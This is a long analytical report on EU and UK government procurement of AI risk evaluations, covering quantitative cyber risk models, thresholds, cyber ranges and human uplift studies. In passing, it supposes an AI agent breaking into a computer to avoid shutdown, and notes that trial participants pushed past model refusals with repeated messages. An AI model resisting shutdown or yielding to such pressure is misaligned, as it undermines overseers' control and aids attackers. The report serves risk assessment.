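The Commission announced the tender in April 2025, before it was ready to accept bids. According to the Future of Life Institute, interested organisations could sign up to hear when more details were available. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the plan on 2 May, so readers of the specialist press had almost four months to find partners before the deadline.

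While it was preparing the tender, the AI Office brought experts from more than 50 organisations to Brussels on 28 April to discuss how to assess systemic risk. According to Irregular's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025), the two main speakers on cyber security were Vas Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, the company that won AISI's direct award for cyber evaluation. The account doesn't connect the meeting with the tender or show that either speaker's organisation later bid.

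The main dates of the tender and the Act overlap:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commission announces the tender |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 25 August 2025 | Bids close |
| January 2026 | Technopolis and its partners hold their first meeting |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules extend to models that were on the market before August 2025 |
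| End of 2028 | The sociotechnical work ends |

Technopolis and its partners started in January, between 129 and 159 days after bids closed, depending on the exact day. This is about as long as DSIT took over its chemistry and biology contract, although the Commission had six lots to handle. The whole process took about nine months from the first notice.

The January start left only six to seven months before enforcement began. A contractor could hold workshops and adapt some public tests in that time, but would struggle to produce a complete set of private tests that depended on the workshops' results. The Commission would have needed to start buying in 2024 to have much more ready by then.

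The delay probably did little harm at first, because the AI Office began enforcement with requests for information, which it could send without test results. Most of the contract period also falls after the powers took effect in August 2026 (about 29 of 36 months if the work lasts three years), so the contractors can adjust their tests to the problems the Office meets in practice. The timing also suits older models, which do not have to comply until August 2027.

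Before August 2026, a contractor could test models that anyone could use but needed the developer's consent to test others, so the Office would have had trouble using finished tests on the models that worried it most. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model led Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

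### What €3 million a year can pay for

FAR.AI and Technopolis both describe contracts of about three years. If the other lots last as long, the tender provides about €3 million a year, or an average of €500,000 per lot. The cyber lot gets the most, at about €667,000 a year, and the agent interface lot the least, at €360,000.

These sums pay for small teams. If an experienced researcher costs €150,000 a year including overheads, the whole tender would pay for about 20 people, and the CBRN lot for four, shared among six organisations. The agent interface money would pay for two or three, before any spending on cloud computing.

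AISI spends far more on individual projects. Its contracts with Rethink Priorities UK and Prolific, which DSIT signed within about a month of each other in the summer of 2025, are together worth £10 million, or €11.5 million at roughly the exchange rate of the time (€1.15 to the pound). That is more than the Commission's entire tender. AISI also has a large technical staff of its own, which further widens the gap in total testing capacity.

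Studies with human participants would use up the Commission's money fastest. DSIT's cyber uplift studies cost about €800,000. Buying the same studies would take 40% of the cyber lot's three-year budget, which also has to cover workshops, tests, briefings and other work. The manipulation lot has a similar problem, because the most direct way to find out whether a model manipulates people is to study people. Prolific's contract works out at about £250,000 per experiment, including its platform. At that price, the lot's €1.2 million would pay for four experiments and almost nothing else.

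The contractors will therefore have to rely heavily on existing or automated tests, and the AI Office will have to choose its large studies carefully. It could also share the cost of some studies with another government or pay for them from a separate budget.

The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff in the AI Office during 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the Act. It is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Assuming each post costs €75,000 a year, all 40 would cost €3 million a year, about the same as the tender. Unlike the tender's contractors, the new staff can work on any case that comes up.

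### Objections to the budget, the entry conditions and the lots

Published criticism of the AI Office's resources has mostly concerned its staff rather than this tender. An early commentary in European Business Review objected that the official headcount seemed to cover the whole Office, including people working on international coordination and beneficial uses of AI rather than enforcement. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

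Virkkunen's reply to Müller is the nearest thing to an answer from the Commission. She said that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. These figures were a clear improvement, but the total suggests the Office had not reached the roughly 160 staff its earlier plan implied. Her figure for the safety unit is slightly higher than the 36 that Stan reported a few days before enforcement began.

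Contracts only partly relieve a staff shortage, because officials still have to attend the workshops, check the tests, read the briefings and decide which studies to order. The safety unit has 40 people, so six contracts could take up a noticeable share of their time.

SamuelK argued that EU contracts for AI work often go to "the same standard consultants", who understand the paperwork but not the technology, because organisations with real expertise do not apply. SamuelK advised groups with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and said every bidder would need at least one substantial earlier project to point to. These were an adviser's rules of thumb, not the Commission's official conditions. SamuelK's company is in the business of helping bidders, although it offered its help free in this case.

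The known results only partly support the complaint. A specialist non-profit leads the CBRN lot, with other specialists as partners. Technopolis is closer to the established consultancies SamuelK had in mind, but its team includes university researchers and TNO, a large Dutch research organisation. Four lead contractors are still unknown, so it isn't possible to tell from public announcements which kind of bidder did better overall.

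Small groups may also have had trouble finding the tender. The Commission classified it under "evaluation consultancy services", a broad category that would also suit a review of a job-training scheme. A company that watches for software or security contracts could easily miss it. Bidders who heard late had little time. SamuelK's post appeared on 20 July, and a webinar where organisations could find partners took place on 18 August, a week before the deadline.

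Some groups could also take part as subcontractors. In a comment below the post, SamuelK shared an AI-generated summary of the tender, in which the restrictions on bidders' countries did not apply to subcontractors. That is weak evidence for a legal rule, and a bidder would have needed to check the tender documents. Subcontracting did help small specialists in practice, such as the three in FAR.AI's group. But a subcontractor depends on the lead contractor for its share of the work and may have little direct contact with the AI Office.

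Dividing the tender into lots also helped specialists, and it means a poor contractor on one lot would not ruin the other five. However, the risks overlap. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a computer to avoid being shut down concerns both the cyber and the loss-of-control contractors, who might each write a test for it or each assume the other will.

The contractors could also produce results that the AI Office cannot easily compare. One may measure harm in deaths, another in euros and a third in the number of people treated unfairly. Five separate report templates would make this worse, so the Office needs to agree on the common parts early. The agent interface also needs early attention, because the other contractors need to know how it works before they write tests for agents. If its development falls behind, they may have to build temporary software and convert their tests later.

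## Building risk models and thresholds

Each of the Commission's five risk contracts includes workshops on a risk model and thresholds. Participants may start from a reasonable worry that is too vague to test, such as "AI will help criminals blackmail companies". They have to turn it into a calculation that a test result could change.

### From a worry to a calculation

The contractor first names the harm, who would cause it and how they would do it. In a hypothetical case, the harm is money lost by medium-sized haulage firms in the EU. Gangs of about ten experienced criminals cause it by breaking into a firm's network, locking its files and demanding payment to unlock them. Attacks by amateur hackers, attacks by foreign spies and attacks on hospitals would each need a separate model, because a single figure for "the chance that a cyber attack succeeds" would average over cases that have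 little in common.

The contractor then splits the route into steps and estimates how often attackers complete each one, with and without AI. Suppose the gangs make 50 attempts a year in total.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network with bought passwords | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Take control of the main servers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Destroy the backups, so the firm cannot restore its files | 0.1 | 0.2 |
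| **Successful attacks a year from 50 attempts** | **0.5** | **1.6** |

Without AI, 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 gives 0.5 successful attacks a year, or one every two years. With AI, 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 gives 1.6. AI doesn't help with the passwords, but the improvements in the other two steps multiply, and the number of successful attacks more than triples. If each one costs the victim €2 million, expected damage rises from €1 million to €3.2 million a year.

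Multiplying like this works only if each figure is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. A gang that has already taken over a firm's servers is probably more skilled than average, so its chance of destroying the backups is higher than a random gang's. The calculation also changes when attackers have several ways to complete a step. If a gang could get in through a fake email (0.1) or a software flaw (0.2) and tries both, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28, provided the two attempts are independent.

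One uncertain estimate can make the whole result uncertain. Suppose the experts agree on everything except the chance that an attacker using AI destroys the backups, which they estimate at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The estimated number of successful attacks then ranges from 0.8 to 3.2 a year. At the low end AI makes only a small difference, while at the high end attacks are more than six times as common as without it.

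This matters most near a threshold. If the public body has decided to act when AI causes one extra successful attack a year, it will act when the yearly total reaches 1.5, which corresponds to a chance of just under 0.19 for the backup step. It would act on one expert's estimate of 0.2 but not on a colleague's estimate of 0.18. The contractor should therefore spend most of its testing money on backups and very little on passwords.

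It also needs a test whose result would change the experts' estimates. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can destroy backups in real company networks. They expect a model with that ability to pass a certain exercise nine times out of ten, and a model without it to pass twice out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a pass raises their estimate to about 66% and a failure lowers it to about 5%. If the exercise were easier and models without the ability passed eight times out of ten, a pass would raise the estimate only to about 33%.

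A Bayesian network links many estimates of this kind, so a new result for one step updates the figure for the whole attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set thresholds, with phishing as its case study.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, the Paris-based organisation that works on risk modelling in FAR.AI's consortium, has published some of the most detailed risk models so far. It began with a small trial that linked one test to one estimate, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, 2025). By December 2025 it had a full method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues,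 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs redirecting invoices to state spies stealing secrets. The researchers chose the nine with four cyber security experts, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.

In one of the nine, which closely resembles the invented case, gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copy the firms' data, lock their files and demand a ransom. SaferAI first estimated the damage such attacks cause without AI, mostly from security companies' reports.

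| Factor | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each step |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about $102 million a year. Changing only the number of gangs, from 1 to 40, raises the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

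The figure of 10 rests on uncertain assumptions. SaferAI assumed that 700 individuals and groups rent ransomware from its makers, and counted about 200 of them as gangs of the right size. It then estimated that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. Published sources disagreed about how many gangs both steal and lock data, so SaferAI used the figure it could apply most directly. Because SaferAI published these steps, a reader who knows the ransomware business can dispute any of the percentages and recalculate the total.

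The researchers also checked the result against payment records. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, which is reassuringly close to the $813 million recorded for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the check provides no evidence about AI.

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. It asked them, for example, how likely a gang would be to complete a certain step with an AI model that could solve test exercises up to a given difficulty. The exercises came from two public tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Each expert had up to 50 questions, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each question, they gave a best guess,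 a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates alone.

SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, puts this exercise at $10,000 and eight weeks for a single scenario. That sum is small compared with the €1.8 million budget of the Commission's CBRN lot, but recruiting experts is harder than funding the work, since four out of five of those approached did not take part.

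For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. When SaferAI compared the simulated and human panels on the ransomware scenario, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human panel's estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests simulated panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. A public body that buys simulated estimates to save money should therefore also pay for human estimates in at least a few scenarios.

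In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how the language model narrowed the ranges it had been given. A contractor who reported only the totals would have hidden that flaw.

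The ranges were very wide. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated panel's estimates gave a most likely total of $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025, and a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. With an AI model able to complete every exercise in both tests, the most likely total was $196 million, and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million can't be fairly compared with the almost identical figure without AI, because SaferAI calculated the two differently.

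Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models leave out a good deal, and assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. AI has advanced considerably since the study, so its "current" estimates are out of date.

The results for individual steps may be more useful than the totals. The human panel judged gaining higher access rights to be a bigger obstacle than moving between computers for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025. The panel's estimates of damage also rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench is harder and more realistic. An official with money for one new test could use these results to decide which steps it should cover and how realistic it should be.

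### Worms, epidemics and blackouts

Ransomware attacks happen every day, so modellers have some records to start from, but public bodies worry more about events that are rare or have never happened.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), by Halstead and Righetti, deals with programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The researchers identified one main bottleneck, developing "elite exploits" that take over widely used software without any action by the user. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them, the extra damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. In a small pilot survey, experts and forecasters roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 when told to assume that the ability to develop elite exploits was widely available.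 The dollar figures are very uncertain, but evaluators now have a specific ability to test for.

Biology offers even less data. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. That increase would raise expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. Nobody can check either percentage against a record of past epidemics of this kind, and decades could pass without one even if both were right.

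A catastrophic attack on the American power grid would also be unprecedented. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a 2026 report by van der Merwe on such an attack, meaning a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyber attack on a grid so far. A modeller can still list the steps the attack would need, but past attacks are little help in estimating the chance that an attacker would complete them all.

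### Where to set the threshold

Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for reactor core damage is less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

AI developers mostly define thresholds in words, and they base them on different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' policies on cyber attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depended on whether the model's help would add harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing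 Google DeepMind's, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether either company had applied its own threshold correctly.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would have happened without AI. They also apply a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model online and lower if only trusted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can remove its safeguards. In the haulage case, AI caused 1.1 extra attacks a year, above the threshold of 1. Restricting the model to trusted customers, with an assumed multiplier of 0.25, would reduce that to about 0.3.

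The researchers chose illustrative values for the cyber calculation in that paper, but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any number. The Commission's CBRN contractors will face the same problem, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* gives no figures or method for setting their thresholds. The contractors may have to settle for a threshold based on ability, such as a score on a virology test, and explain in words why that score is worrying.

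The AI Act already contains one numerical threshold. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Officials can apply this threshold without a risk model, but it measures the computing power used in training rather than the harm the model could cause.

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what they are. Until the AI Office settles on a method, two developers could reach very different risk estimates for similar models and both plausibly claim to have followed the Code.

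A threshold also has to specify whether small harms add up. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A thousand extortion attacks costing €2 million each would do more damage in total, but none would reach that level. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* argues that the Code's wording on large-scale cyber attacks could cover many smaller attacks as well as a single very large one. The Commission's cyber contractor needs to know from the AI Office whether smaller attacks count before it designs its tests, because a model that helps thousands of ordinary criminals may be no use to someone attacking a power grid.

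### The review of AISI's methods

On 2 October 2025, DSIT signed a £63,542.92 contract with SaferAI for an outside review of how AISI assesses risk, and published the award the same day (DSIT, 2025). The only published description of the work is its title, "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". The notice does not show which methods SaferAI was to examine, how long it had or what it would deliver.

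DSIT awarded the contract directly, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons", and repeated that phrase in the form's space for an explanation. The notice records only one bid but lists a lowest offer of £63,542.92 and a highest of £64,000.

SaferAI was a sensible choice because it was about to publish one of the first systematic attempts to quantify cyber risks from AI. But other organisations could also have done the work. The Berkeley group that proposed using Bayesian networks published its paper three months later, and GovAI published three risk models in the first seven months of 2026, so both must have had people working on the subject at about the time of the award. SaferAI also has its own method to promote, so a second reviewer with a different approach would have been useful.

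Two searches in December 2026 found no published version of the review. AISI may have good reasons to keep parts of it private, especially if it describes how the institute assesses weapons risks. A summary would still help other public bodies trying to solve the same problems, and would let outsiders see whether AISI changed anything in response to the review.

### The objection of false precision

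Critics of this kind of modelling object that it presents guesses as measurements. A figure of $102 million a year looks as if it came from an insurer's accounts, but much of it depends on assumptions about how many gangs there are and how often they attack. For an event that has never happened, nobody can tell whether the experts tend to guess too high or too low.

In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien doubted that multiplying many small estimates, as SaferAI does, was better than describing an AI model to experts and asking how much damage they expected. Experts who answer the broad question can allow for things that SaferAI's risk models leave out, such as more criminals attempting attacks as they become more profitable, or firms spending more on defence as losses mount. Fabien also argued that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree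 with the structure of the risk model. Using only their answers on the steps would hide that disagreement.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer. Two experts who are asked a broad question may imagine different attacks, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. A step-by-step model also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender or test designer needs to know. SaferAI conceded that its models' biggest weakness was probably that they did not account for such reactions.

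The evidence for asking narrow questions is modest. SaferAI cited a textbook that refers to three studies dated between 1988 and 1996, and acknowledged that the studies' results might not carry over to AI. It had not compared the two approaches itself because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

The history of nuclear safety suggests that an explicit model, which breaks a risk into steps, can be useful even when there is good reason to doubt its totals. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first large study to calculate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances of smaller failures. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with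 faults of that kind.

Reactors are easier to model than general-purpose AI because engineers can list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can write such a list in advance. A model of AI risk can therefore state its assumptions clearly and still omit an important attack.

The experts' answers also give reasons for caution. If the experts judged their own uncertainty well, they should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the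 starting value.

Publishing the assumptions lets others correct them, but only if someone has data to check them against. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents. Its researchers suggest that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, reviewers could look for the mistake. That would work for a very large rise, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed because estimates of the annual worldwide cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even if AI doubled the damage in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the extra $102 million would be about a thousandth of the lowest estimate.

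Some researchers use broad bands instead of precise figures, with each band covering roughly a tenfold range. This better reflects how much they know, but a band may be too wide to settle a decision. In the haulage case, a band from 1 to 10 successful attacks a year would contain both the estimate of 1.6 and the threshold of 1.5, so it would not show whether the risk was above the threshold.

The AI Office or AISI could test Fabien's objection fairly cheaply by asking one panel to estimate each step of an attack and another to estimate the total damage. If the total calculated from the steps differed from the direct estimate by a factor of ten, officials would have a strong reason to look for something missing from the step-by-step model before basing a threshold on it. SaferAI hopes to run a similar test.

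## Building and running model evaluations

Once a risk model has narrowed a concern to one or two steps of an attack, someone has to build a test for those steps. A contractor may deliver exam questions, software, a simulated company network, a study with a few thousand participants, or a record of attacks on a model's safeguards. Officials have to interpret each kind of result differently, because scoring 60% on an exam means something quite different from breaking into a network in six out of ten attempts.

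### Question sets and expert marking

Question sets are usually the cheapest tests to run. DSIT's £950,000 chemistry and biology contract required Deloitte to supply questions, marking schemes and human experts' scores. In the original advertisement, DSIT also asked for help calibrating automatic graders and for "compliance evaluations", which presumably check whether a model complies with requests it should refuse. All of AISI's biological research had to use peaceful applications of biology.

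AISI needs automatic graders because its evaluations produce so many answers. It normally gives a model each task ten times, so a set of 280 questions produces 2,800 answers per model. An expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 233 hours to mark them all. A language model can mark them instead, if experts first mark a sample to find out how often it makes mistakes.

Suppose the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly will score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. AISI can correct the score if it knows both error rates, so the contractor should deliver both rates along with the questions.

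UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models of 2025 beat the biology experts by 60% in relative terms, scoring about 61% (38 × 1.6). The comparison depends on who counted as an expert. AISI accepted people with at least four years' experience in biosecurity policy as equivalent to PhD holders, and some of them may know little about laboratory technique. A model that beats the group's average could still do worse than a specialist in each question's topic.

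For longer tasks, the model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and a grader scores them out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential part is missing. AISI had some of the instructions tested in a laboratory to check that high-scoring procedures worked. Without that check, a high score might show only that the model writes convincingly.

UK AISI does not link these results to any contract, although Deloitte's contract included some laboratory studies. Published results are also hard to link to FutureHouse, an American research organisation that received £235,084 in January 2024 for work that DSIT (2024) described only as "tool-enabled bio evals". AISI later published results from biological design tasks in which models could search the web and use specialist software, but did not say who had built the tasks.

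### Simulated networks

For cyber tests, AISI at first relied mainly on capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to grade because software only has to check whether the model has found the right piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving to larger cyber ranges. Most exercises used only Linux servers, let every machine reach all the others and contained few false trails. The exercises also rarely had the monitoring that a company uses to catch an intruder. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

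DSIT has bought at least two ranges to almost the same specification. Hack The Box, a company known for hacking exercises, won a £590,500 contract for one that imitates critical national infrastructure, according to Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*. Contracts Finder (2025) lists another that imitates a company's internal network, which DSIT awarded on 10 January 2025 for a start on 13 March. The supplier has to provide:

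- a network that works with AISI's Inspect software
- tasks for a model that can use tools (AISI provides the agent itself)
- a working solution to every task
- an automatic grader that gives details of how the model did
- results from human testers, with an estimate of the expertise each task requires

The contractor's solutions help AISI tell a broken task from a hard one. If a badly configured server makes two of ten tasks impossible, even a perfect model can score only 80%. AISI can run the solutions before each round of tests to confirm that everything still works.

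A detailed grader is most useful when models fail. Two models may both fail to shut down a simulated power station, even though one never gets past the login page and the other reaches the control system. A pass-or-fail grade would hide that difference. Ghanem described measuring partial progress by setting checkpoints within a task or by analysing the record of what the model did.

Human results on the same tasks help evaluators interpret a model's scores. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If an expert guesses that a 30-minute task takes an hour, a model that solves it gets credit for an hour's work. The longest tasks had the fewest human results, although they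 matter most for judging the strongest models.

AISI has also published results from its ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a range called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security company with designing and building the ranges behind this research. AISI doesn't mention a contract in that statement, or Hack The Box in its account of the results.

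Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 31% to 83%, and three out of ten with a rate of about 11% to 60%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The networks were small and had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. A success therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack once inside a poorly protected network, but not that it could get into a well-defended one unnoticed. AISI plans to add active defences, which will make its ranges more realistic and more expensive.

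### Studies with people

A model's score on a range measures what the model can do alone. To find out how much it helps a person, researchers have to recruit participants. Prolific recruits them for AISI under its £5 million contract. The contract's published description does not include designing the studies or analysing the results.

DSIT planned about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 participants who would each spend about four hours, for a total of about 16,000 participant-hours. It also planned 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies of AI's wider effects on its users, such as emotional dependence. Most would have about 1,000 participants, but the number could range from 400 to 25,000. Each task would take 10 to 90 minutes. With 1,000 participants per study, these studies would add between 3,300 and 60,000 participant-hours.

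The earlier figure of £250,000 per experiment came from dividing the money among only the uplift studies. Dividing it among all 40 to 60 studies gives an average of between £83,000 and £125,000, so the Commission's manipulation lot could pay for about eight to twelve studies instead of four.

#### How small an effect a study can detect

Suppose 200 people take part in an uplift study, half with AI and half without, and about 50% of those without it complete the task. Even if AI made no difference, the two groups' success rates would differ by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that chance difference, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 7.1 percentage points.

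Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both targets, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the chance of detection). With a standard error of 7.1 points, that is about 20 points. The study can therefore reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70%, but will probably miss one from 50% to 60%.

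| People in the study, in two equal groups | Smallest difference it can reliably detect around a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20 points |
| 400 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 9 points |
| 25,000 | 2 points |

An AI model may change people's opinions by only a few points, which is a good reason to make the impact studies larger. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

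Studies also need more participants when successes are rare. In the earlier invented example, 1 in 100 attackers succeeded without AI and 3 in 100 with it. With 100 people in each group, there would typically be one success without AI and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 800 people in each group. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring progress through the steps of an attack, since many more people will complete an early step than the whole attack.

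Running 20 studies also makes false alarms likely. If AI had no effect in any of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant result. AISI can guard against this by having researchers register their main measure before they see the data.

#### The RAND cyber trial

AISI commissioned a trial from RAND, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues reported it in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three simulated attacks. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

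AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Even if all participants are treated as one population, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 novices, and comparing them could reliably detect only differences of about 32 points or more. The 18-point result is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a large uplift. The harder attacks provided even less evidence about uplift, because nearly everyone failed them, leaving almost no difference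 to measure.

Some other findings are useful for designing the next test. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, perhaps because it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and safeguards, so a criminal using a model without safeguards might get more help than the participants did.

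DSIT probably commissioned the trial through its £692,955 contract with RAND Europe for cyber uplift studies. The subject and supplier match, but neither source mentions the other, and the trial ran three months past the end date in DSIT's contract notice. If the contract paid for this trial alone, the trial cost about £4,400 per participant. Prolific's contract works out at about £110 to £210 per participant, but it covers much shorter sessions and excludes design and analysis.

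A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. An uplift study of chatbots can thus miss the risk from agents that need hardly any human help. A contractor can reduce this gap cheaply by running agents on the same tasks during the human study.

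#### Laboratory studies

In August 2024, DSIT gave Imperial College Projects a £210,281 contract for a laboratory trial. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes giving people doing a biology task help from internet search, a leading language model or a human expert. The expert group is useful because it lets evaluators compare the model with a human tutor. If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, it is nearly as useful as a tutor who raises it to 35%, but a poor substitute for one who raises it to 90%.

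This contract is not named in any published result, but UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. It also reports that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that using the model caused their success, because more determined people may both use the model more and work harder.

AISI also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so this does not mean the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%.

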